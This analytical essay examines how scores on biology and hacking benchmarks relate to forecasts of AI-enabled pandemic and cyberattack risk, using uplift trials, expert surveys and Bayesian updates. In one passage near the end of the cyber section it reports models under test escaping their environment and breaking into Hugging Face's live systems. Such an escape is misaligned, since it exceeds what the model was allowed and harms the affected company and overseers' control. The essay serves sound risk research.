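The newest models still have trouble with ordinary lab decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked what the lab should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A novice user, unlike an expert, usually couldn't supply that hint. But the criteria follow what the lab actually decided, so an agent may have lost marks for proposing a reasonable alternative.

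Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw lab data, because older tests often use tidy images chosen for publication. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra also included an outside firm's test of how much of a lab project the model could carry out alone, but the lab was simulated (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Tests like these probably predict how much a model would help with real lab work better than multiple-choice questions do, but no novice takes part in them.

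### Trials are out of date when they appear

An obvious objection to relying on the Active Site trial is that its models are old. Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By the end of that year, its models were several generations behind.

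The users were also inexperienced with AI. They had only four hours of training, while a determined attacker might spend months learning which questions get good answers. Other people could also build tools that make a model easier to use. Hong and colleagues accept this and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

It isn't clear how much practice would have helped, though. People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate is imprecise. People with AI also came to think less of it between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

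In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working lab, a stock of materials and models with no filters, and they didn't have to hide what they were doing. They also practised the stages as separate tasks instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. These differences make it hard to tell whether the trial's results are better or worse than what a real attacker could achieve.

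GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points higher than o3 on the VCT, but that gain doesn't show whether the 5.2% completion rate would now be 6% or 30%. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it wasn't sure how the uplift it measured in evaluations translates into the real world. An analyst can at least start from an old measurement of how people perform in a lab and adjust it for better models, but the VCT alone doesn't provide that starting point.

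Righetti proposes that researchers run a lab trial about every six months and that developers keep using benchmarks to check each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than funding it, since this one took four people more than a year.

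Righetti acknowledges that the plan works only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial shows that they need to, so it doesn't work for models that people have already downloaded.

### What a virology score means a year later

When the experts gave their 1.5% estimate in early 2025, they had to guess how much a model with a high VCT score would help someone in a lab. The trial gives fairly good evidence of how much such models helped in mid-2025. A model that matched the best team of virologists on the test could still mislead beginners about a design step, and it added little to their chance of finishing the work.

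The same score may not mean the same thing in 2026, a problem called construct drift. A newer model with o3's score could be more useful in practice if it makes fewer design errors, handles vague questions better and can operate lab software. The VCT doesn't test these skills, so they can improve without changing the score. Users can also change, and a novice who has used AI daily for two years may get more out of o3 itself than the trial's participants did.

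The same score can also come to indicate less risk if developers train heavily on biology questions or strengthen their filters. In the computer-based study, almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past mid-2025 safeguards, so filters made little difference then. Developers have since strengthened them on some models.

A VCT score that matches the top team is probably a better indicator of practical danger now than it was when o3 reached it. Rodriguez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, but the improved models they tested are newer and may score higher on the VCT. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary progress that would show up as a higher score, and some may be drift.

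A trial could separate the effect of newer models from the effect of people getting better at using AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 for the same software task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. In biology, researchers could choose an old and a new model with the same VCT score and give each to a group of novices for the same lab tasks. If the group with the new model did better, the same score would now correspond to more help with lab work. Repeating the test with the old model and a later group of novices would show how much of the change comes from people getting better at using AI.

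Until someone does this, the trial is much better evidence about 2025 than about 2028, the year the epidemic forecast covers. It suggests that the models that first met the condition probably could not guide most beginners through the work. Whether a 2028 model could do so depends largely on how much of the remaining difficulty comes from bad advice, which developers are steadily reducing, and how much comes from beginners' lack of practice at the bench.

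## A second case: cyberattack estimates tied to a hacking benchmark

In March 2025 the AI risk organisation SaferAI published a small study that tied part of a cyberattack estimate to a hacking benchmark. Models have since passed that benchmark completely. There is also much more evidence than in biology about what such models can do in realistic conditions and how criminals use them.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scenario in which a crime group gets into a large American company's systems with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The study estimates only the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware once the phishing has succeeded. Its percentages are therefore much higher than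 the chance that a whole attack works, and they aren't yearly risks.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle's difficulty is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles, rated from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, experts estimated the crime group's chance of success with a model's help, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

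The experts started from a figure of 25% for a group with no model, taken from professional forecasters in another study. They also had to assume that the group could use the model freely, either by getting round its safeguards or by having its own copy. This makes the condition clearer than in the epidemic forecast, which did not specify whether the group had free use of the model.

The study concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

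These figures come from very few people. SaferAI invited 20 experts and nine took part, two of whom left after the first hour. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misreading the question, which left five usable answers for each of the three hardest puzzles. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it and revise. They saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt this raised their estimates.

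### Two groups and two answers

The experts worked in two separate groups, whose final answers were very different:

| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The published range of 40% to 65% doesn't show this split. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside that range.

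Group A argued that many crime groups have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard technical problems. They also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware development. Group B thought a puzzle isolates one technical challenge, while real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

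The discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, one expert in Group A first answered 40%, closer to Group B's 32% and 35% than to the 55% and 60% given by the other two members of Group A. After talking to those two, the expert moved to 55%. With so few people, the size of the gap may partly reflect who happened to be in which group, although both arguments are reasonable and other experts might make them.

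### Why the score couldn't settle it

The two groups mainly disagreed about P(C|S), the chance that the dangerous ability exists given the score. Let C be the ability to help a typical crime group through the whole messy job of making and deploying malware. Suppose, for illustration, that the group succeeds 80% of the time if a model has this ability and 25% of the time if it doesn't. On the fourth puzzle, Group A's average of 58% then implies a 60% chance of the ability:

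0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58%

Group B's 33% implies a chance of only about 15%:

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 25% ≈ 33%

Both groups' estimates already assumed that a model had solved the puzzle, so when a real model solves it, one group should still say 58% and the other 33%. The groups nearly agreed about a model that could solve only the easiest puzzle, but differed by more than 30 percentage points about one that could solve the hardest. Progress on the benchmark therefore made their disagreement matter more. They would need evidence about the ability itself to resolve it.

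The rating system causes a smaller problem. Some of the experts suspected that certain puzzles took people a long time because they were tedious rather than difficult. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) later tested four open models and found that some did better on puzzles rated hard than on puzzles rated medium. A model that solves one five-hour puzzle may therefore still fail several easier ones, which makes "the hardest puzzle it can solve" an unreliable condition. This matters less once a model can solve every puzzle.

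### When models passed Cybench

Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, reached that point in February 2026, eleven months after the study. In its safety report for the model, Anthropic reported an average success rate of 93% on single attempts, up from 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, Opus 4.6 solved them all, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated.

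Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle on every attempt. Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, and the corrected score for Opus 4.6 was 100% as well. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 puzzles for the first report and 35 for the second, so the scores may leave out a few hard ones.

Specialised systems may have reached that score earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). By late 2025 the company considered the public benchmarks useless. But its agents had extra training and help from human experts, so their results don't show what a model could do on its own.

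Cybench's puzzles come from public competitions, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. That probably isn't the main reason their Cybench scores rose quickly, because they also improved quickly on other puzzles. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

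Evaluators have replaced Cybench with tests based on real software. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must find and reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was also reporting results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

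Scores on some of the replacement tests are already nearing the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 93 on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, and 83.6 on CyberGym. ExploitGym scores still have room to rise, at 25 under a two-hour limit and 35 under a six-hour limit.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and The Decoder reports that they saturated AISI's own set of tasks.

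### The same score, very different models

After the grading correction, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench, so the study's 40% to 65% range applies to both. But tests closer to real attacks show a big difference between them.

One of these tests used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. In earlier work with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from flaws that Mozilla had since fixed, and Mythos Preview reliably turned them into working attacks. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have attacked ordinary Firefox users.

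AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts.

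The Opus 4.6 result supports Group B, because the model could solve essentially all the puzzles but still couldn't carry out a whole attack. But Group B's argument held for only about two months after the benchmark was saturated. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

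Other tests support the same conclusion. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of simulated networks, leading AI systems could complete a meaningful share of realistic attack tasks, including moving through company-like networks and getting past some of the defences on individual machines.

An accident in July 2026 gave evidence from outside a simulation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing, with safeguards deliberately relaxed, escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No human attacker directed the break-in, and Hugging Face's systems were as messy as any real company's. Although this is only one incident, it is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only solve isolated puzzles.

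Group A was closer to the truth about what the models can do, though it was a little early. The evidence is weaker on whether a typical crime group can get the same results from them.

### What attackers have done with AI

*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, so criminals clearly do want help with the study's step. Only 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although these are only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study in detail.

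Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap fits Group A's view that AI can fill in for missing technical knowledge. The most dangerous attackers stood out for the software they built around the model, which let it carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In its longer analysis, Anthropic distinguishes attackers by this kind of coordination instead of technical skill. Group B had similarly said that few people know how to use a model well.

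Skill played a larger role in records from attackers' own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from these machines. Novices produced malware that technically worked, but it did little and they couldn't improve it. Skilled attackers built much more sophisticated tools. Safeguards rarely stopped either group, which makes the study's assumption of free access more realistic than it might seem.

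These logs don't fully support either group. Group A expected AI to help because many criminals lack skill, but the least skilled criminals seem to gain less than the experts. Group B expected little benefit for real malware operations, but the experts gain a lot. The 25% starting figure also suggests people who already know something about malware, since complete beginners would presumably succeed much less often. The results for skilled attackers are probably more relevant to them than the results for novices.

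The step also requires the group to deploy the malware successfully after writing it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, whose products detected all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to write but hasn't yet helped attackers get it past defences.

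The 12 out of 405 isn't a success rate, so it supports Group B less than it seems to. Many of the samples were researchers' demonstrations that nobody had aimed at a real company, and some were ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. The records from protected computers also end in June 2025, when models were still far from saturating Cybench. They provide some evidence about the 30% to 35% estimate for early 2025 models but almost none about the 40% to 65% estimate.

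Results from the security company Arctic Wolf are more worrying. It found that 39% of the AI-assisted malware it analysed had escaped every antivirus program that works by recognising known malware. This is compatible with Unit 42's finding, because Unit 42 credits much of its detection to tools that watch how a program behaves. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of its samples to known targeted attacks or known attackers, so its results may not apply to the study's scenario, which is a targeted attack. But the true share may be higher, because a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving such links.

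### Whether any of this bears on the estimate

Reports of AI-assisted attacks have increased. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw such attacks nearly double in a year. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 incidents for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%).

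These counts can't show which group was right, because the groups estimated the chance of success at one step and nobody records how many attempts fail there. Suppose 100 crime groups reach the malware step in one year and 25 succeed. If 50 succeed the next year, AI may have doubled the success rate to 50%, near Group A's answers. Or the success rate may still be 25%, with 200 groups now reaching the step because AI has made phishing easier. Either way, the number of victims would be the same. Reporting can also increase because investigators have started looking for signs of AI.

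The cyber ranges have the opposite limitation. They record every attempt, but they mostly test how a model moves through a network, which is part of other steps in the scenario. Success there is good evidence that a model can handle connected problems, which weakens Group B's main argument, but it doesn't directly measure whether criminals can deploy malware at a large company.

An uplift study could measure that directly if the participants had the skills of a typical crime group and worked on a defended test network. Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of study and don't think building more puzzles would help.

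Without one, the evidence rules out the extremes better than it supports a particular number. Group B's estimate of 38% looks too low for attackers who can build good tools around a 2026 model, since these models can now handle much of the messy work that Group B doubted they could do. Group A's estimate of 70% or more is still unproven for attacks on a company with good defences. In a 2026 interview, Unit 42's director of threat intelligence still saw no need for organisations to redesign their defences because of AI-assisted attacks.

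### Why hacking tests may understate the risk

In biology, good answers to written questions turned out to be a poor guide to how novices did in the lab. Hacking tests can be a better guide to real-world ability, because a model can carry out the task itself on real software, with the tools an attacker would use. Nobody has to run a long trial to see whether novices can follow its advice. What a model can do is also closer to what a person can do with it, because the person may only need to start the model.

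A passed test can even make a model look less dangerous than it is, partly because the score has a maximum. The first comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used several benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. According to the research group Epoch AI, this helped to hide how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

Evaluators also limit how long a model can work. AISI stopped its range tests after 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), while Mythos Preview was still making progress. A well-funded attacker could let it continue. Biology has no close equivalent, because extra computing time can't give a novice steadier hands or make cells grow faster.

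However, some features of the tests make them easier than attacking a well-defended network. AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access to them. The study's scenario involves a large company, which would normally have a security team and monitoring software.

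Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source projects to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. How much this lowers the risk depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, which would test the part of Group B's argument that the 2026 results do not settle.

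## Revising the number

Nobody seems to have asked the hacking experts again after models solved every Cybench puzzle. For epidemic risk, Parry and colleagues ran something close to a second round after models had matched the top virologists. They asked a new group of people about almost the same event, and the group's answer was far from 1.5%.

### The later survey

The survey originated in the laboratory trial, whose organisers approached the forecasters in August 2025, months after o3's virology result became public. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before anyone knew the trial's result, the respondents predicted it and gave a probability for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

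The median respondent expected 12% of novices with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of novices with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. These groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill helps more than lab experience.

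Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. Three months later, Parry and colleagues surveyed them again, now that they knew the trial's result and had seen each other's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

That fall may depend on how the sample is counted, because a footnote gives a starting median of 0.2% for a differently counted sample, which would mean no change. The individual answers are firmer evidence. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. Seeing other people's forecasts may have caused some of the movement, and the answers ended up much closer together. But seeing those forecasts should have raised low answers about as often as it lowered high ones, so the trial probably caused the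 overall drop.

The drop in the respondents' estimate of outbreak risk was small for such a surprising result. They cut their estimate of the chance that novices could make a virus by much more. That is reasonable if they thought novices' lab skill was only one of several things the risk of an outbreak depends on.

### Why 0.3% and not 1.5%

According to TIME, the earlier survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. If its experts had stood by their conditional estimate and learned nothing else relevant, they would have put the risk at about 1.5% later that year. The new group, surveyed when models had already matched the top virologists, put it at 0.3%.

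The difference in how the event was defined can't explain this. Williams and colleagues asked about an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. A broader definition can only make the event more likely, so Parry's group should have given a slightly higher figure, if anything.

The surveys also reached different people. Chance in who replied isn't enough to explain the gap. Three quarters of the new group answered 1% or less, which would almost never happen in a random sample of 77 from a pool where half would say 1.5% or more. The mix of specialists and generalists probably isn't the cause either, since both groups gave similar answers in the earlier survey.

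A difference in how the researchers found their experts could still explain the result. Expert opinion on this risk varies so widely that one group of biosecurity specialists could easily give an estimate five times lower than another group's. In that case, the new group might have said 0.06% before models reached the score and 0.3% afterwards, and the fivefold increase would be real. Nobody asked the new group for an estimate beforehand, so this remains possible.

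Safeguards explain the gap only if people became more hopeful about them during 2025. The earlier experts put the risk at 0.4% with strong protections in place, but that forecast had a different condition and assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders, which the law still didn't require when TIME reported on the survey in July 2025. Filters on models weren't much of an obstacle in mid-2025 either. The respondents were forecasting 2028, so they may have expected better protection by then, but the earlier experts could have expected the same.

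Perhaps many respondents didn't know that models had reached the score, since Parry and colleagues don't report telling them. If the earlier forecast was right, the people who knew would have had a median of 1.5%, so at least half of them would have answered 1.5% or more. Only about a quarter of all respondents answered more than 1%, so no more than about half of the whole group could have known. About half or more may have missed the result, but that seems unlikely, because biosecurity experts and virologists made up 61% of the group and the result had been in the news.

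The remaining explanation is that people no longer understood a high virology score in the way the question relied on. Experts had expected such a model in the 2030s, but by the autumn of 2025 many of them could have been using one as a chatbot for months. It may have seemed less formidable than the model they had pictured.

They still expected AI to more than double novices' success in the lab trial. With the worked example's figures, an overall risk of 0.3% would mean only a 4% chance of the dangerous ability, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. They more likely thought that the ability adds less to the risk than the example assumes. Even supposing that a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they raised their median estimate only to 0.7%.

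The form of the question may also affect whether people revise their number. The earlier survey asked how a risk would change under each of 13 scenarios, which may have made respondents feel they were expected to change their estimates. People who are simply asked for the risk don't feel that pressure.

The published figures don't show whether the later survey's median is lower because the two groups differed or because experts changed their minds about what the score means. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after models reached the score, or remind a random half of respondents that models had reached it. For now, differences between the groups and less faith in the score seem to explain more of the gap than safeguards or ignorance do.

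### Keeping the figure as a precaution

In July 2025 TIME reported on the earlier survey under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. Models could already do what the question described, so the article applied the fivefold increase to the present. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that AI could give many more people the expertise to cause a pandemic on purpose. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute that ran the survey, said more cautiously that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk".

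The article warned that forecasts of rare events are inexact and that the respondents had misjudged how fast AI was improving. But it also described pandemics as possibly five times more likely than a year earlier, which isn't what the experts said, since both their figures were for 2028.

The best argument for keeping 1.5% is that underestimating the risk would do much more harm than overestimating it. The epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If nobody can tell which figure is right, preparing for the higher one makes sense as long as the preparations cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

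The trial also didn't measure some of the risk, because it involved only novices. In a post for METR, Righetti points out that AI might also help teams of experts with new designs, and that studies of this would be much harder to run. If the experts who earlier estimated 1.5% were counting such teams, a disappointing result for novices is no reason to drop that part of the estimate.

The probability should, however, be a best guess, with caution left to the decision. A planner who raises the probability to be safe and then gives extra weight to the deaths has counted the same worry twice. It is also not obvious how people would lower a figure they keep for safety's sake when the evidence improves.

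The case for precautions holds whether the risk estimate is 1.5% or 0.3%. Righetti argues that developers should build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use exposes faults such as refusing harmless scientific questions.

### Lowering the figure because the test was a weak guide

Righetti also makes the case for a lower estimate, arguing that the trial suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had thought from the benchmark results alone. Several people lowered their estimates somewhat after seeing the trial. The 26 respondents who lowered their forecasts presumably reasoned similarly.

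Peppin and colleagues held an earlier version of this view, concluding in December 2024 that the scientific evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological risk. They wanted analysts to study the whole chain leading to an attack, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of concentrating on models' knowledge. They wrote before o3, so their conclusion doesn't establish anything about later models, but their warning about relying on tests of the model alone has held up well.

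The position's strength is that the trial measured how much a high-scoring model would help someone doing lab work, which the earlier experts had to guess.

The people who predicted the trial best also gave lower risk estimates. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 respondents with the most accurate forecasts across 12 questions about the trial gave a median risk of 0.18% before learning the result and 0.10% afterwards. This is suggestive at most, because the cut-off of 15 people was arbitrary and the gap between 0.18% and 0.3% is tiny compared with the spread of opinion. Skill at predicting a lab trial also may not carry over to predicting a rare epidemic.

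It's harder to say how far to lower the estimate. The people in the follow-up survey never gave 1.5%, so their 0.2% isn't a revision of it. Their median fell by a third, so one crude option is to lower the 1.5% by the same proportion, to 1%.

Righetti doesn't consider the trial conclusive either, because the participants' inexperience with AI may have kept them from getting all the help the models could offer.

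### Treating the figure as void and asking again

On the remaining view, the 1.5% described an imagined model and lost its purpose once people could try the real one. TIME reported that the forecasters planned to survey the same experts again, to see whether the experts' risk estimates had risen as they had predicted. The work was going to take months, and no results seem to have appeared. It would have been the cleanest test of the 1.5%, since it would have avoided comparing different people.

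The trial's organisers support repeated measurement for similar reasons. Active Site calls its result a snapshot of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues argue that biosecurity policy has to adapt to new evidence rather than rest on a fixed judgment about current models. Righetti adds that the trial settled how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Anyone forecasting now can start from that figure, which the earlier experts didn't have.

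Asking again can also be much quicker if AI models do the forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a regularly updated dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. Each model first predicts what the best AI system will score on a general capability index six months later. It then estimates various risks, assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. In September 2026, the estimated chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when each model assumed a score at the upper quartile of its own prediction. Catastrophe here means a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so the figure can't replace the 1.5%. The method is still useful here because a score has little time to change its meaning in six months.

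New forecasts aren't necessarily better. The four models estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5% to 7.5%, while human experts who answered a similar question said 2%. One AI model has matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but nobody can check how accurate forecasts are for kinds of catastrophe that have never happened. Human experts have also been wrong, misjudging both the date of the virology result and the outcome of the trial. People also need some basis for their decisions while a new survey is under way.

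The 1.5% estimate is not a reliable guide to what experts think now, because the only people known to have answered since models reached the score gave a fifth of that. The 0.2% estimate is no more reliable as a current figure, because it was a response to a trial of mid-2025 models. The best remedy would be a new survey of the original experts. Until there is one, it is sensible to adjust the old estimate and list every assumption, so that others can change the ones they disagree with.

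### Working the trial into the estimate

In the worked example, the chance that the dangerous ability exists, given the score, was 50%. The risk was 2.8% with the ability and 0.2% without it, which gave 1.5% overall. Let E be the trial's finding of no significant benefit. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of the ability:

P(C|S, E) = P(E|C, S) × P(C|S) / [P(E|C, S) × P(C|S) + P(E|not C, S) × P(not C|S)]

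Suppose that a trial would find no benefit 20% of the time if the ability exists and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The result is then four times likelier without the ability, and the new chance is:

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2

The risk becomes 0.2 × 2.8% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.72%, a little under half the original estimate.

Four is probably too high for this trial. The detection rates that Hong and colleagues calculated imply that a result of no significant benefit is about 3.5 times as likely if there is no effect as if the odds of success triple, and about 1.5 times as likely as if they double. If an ability counts as dangerous only when it at least triples the odds, the estimate falls to 0.78%. If doubling them is enough, it falls only to 1.24%. An analyst therefore has to decide how much help counts as dangerous before using the trial to revise the estimate.

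Beyond the main result, people with AI got further through nearly every task, which is more likely if the models helped. Active Site estimates that an average novice with AI would succeed at between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate of one without it. That range includes a doubling, so anyone who considers a doubling dangerous should lower the risk estimate by less than the main result alone would suggest.

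The same evidence moves experts by different amounts, even if they all began at 1.5%. One expert might have been 90% sure of the ability and put the risk with it at 1.64%. After a trial result that is four times as likely without the ability as with it, that expert is 69% sure and estimates the risk at 1.2%. Another expert, who gave the ability a 20% chance and put the risk with it at 6.7%, ends up at 0.58% after the same result. The first expert's estimate falls less because a trial result leaves someone who was nearly certain still fairly confident. In the earlier example, news of narrow training lowered the more confident experts' estimates more, because it cut everyone's confidence in the ability to the same 10%.

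### How a newer model weakens the evidence

All these calculations treat the trial as a test of the ability in question. But the worked example concerns an ability that some available model has by 2028, and the trial tested models from mid-2025. If a later model is the first to have the ability, the trial would have found nothing anyway.

An analyst can allow for this by estimating one more number, the chance that mid-2025 models already had the ability if some model has it by 2028. Suppose it is 50%. The chance of the trial's result is then 50% if some model has the ability by 2028 (the average of 20% and 80%), and still 80% if none does. The result is now only 1.6 times as likely if no model has the ability by 2028 as if one does, and the risk is 1.2% instead of 0.72%.

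| Chance that mid-2025 models already had the ability, if some model has it by 2028 | How many times likelier the trial's result is without the ability | Chance of the ability after the trial | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 20% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 38% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 45% | 1.37% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 1.5% |

The more an analyst expects from later models, the closer the estimate stays to 1.5%. Someone who thinks mid-2025 models could not have had the ability learns nothing about 2028 from the trial, however well the researchers ran it.

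Two findings make the lower rows of the table more plausible than the top one. In their review of the trial's records, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the models that misled participants in the DNA task. On a test of practical methods in molecular biology, the field that task belongs to, SecureBio recorded 56% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and later about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain of a few points on a written test is much weaker evidence than the review of what went wrong in the lab.

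Better advice can also itself be evidence for the ability. Suppose an analyst has reached a risk estimate of 1.2%, with a 38% chance of the ability, and thinks such an improvement is twice as likely if some model will have the ability by 2028 than if none will. The chance of the ability rises to 56% and the risk to about 1.6%, slightly above the experts' starting figure.

That last step is justified only if the improvement was unexpected. The original 50% was a guess about 2028, so it already allowed for some progress before then. An analyst who had always expected models to fix these mistakes by 2026 should stay at 1.2%.

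## What companies did when their models passed the tests

A forecaster can adjust an estimate slightly after an ambiguous test result, but a company about to release a model has to decide whether to add stronger safeguards. Its frontier safety framework sets a capability threshold for that decision, and tests provide much of the evidence on whether the model has reached it. By 2025 the leading models scored so well on biology tests that the decision had become difficult.

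### Why a low score settles more than a high one

Tests of dangerous knowledge are better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it. A model that can't answer written questions about virology almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a virus, because that takes the same knowledge and much more. But a model may answer the questions well and still lack the other abilities it would need to guide a novice.

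Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that 95% of models with the ability would pass a quick test, as would 60% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 3%, and if it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. With the risks from the worked example (2.8% with the ability and 0.2% without it), a fail would lower the risk estimate from 0.72% to 0.28%, while a pass would raise it to 0.94%.

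The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Once 95% of the models without the ability also pass, passing no longer changes the initial 20% chance that a model has the ability.

Suppose the company will do without the safeguards only if the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 5%, and will announce that it has crossed only if the chance is above 90%. If the model fails the test, the company can do without the safeguards, but a pass puts the chance at 28%, so the company can neither clear the model nor say that it is dangerous. What happens next depends on whether its policy requires it to prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

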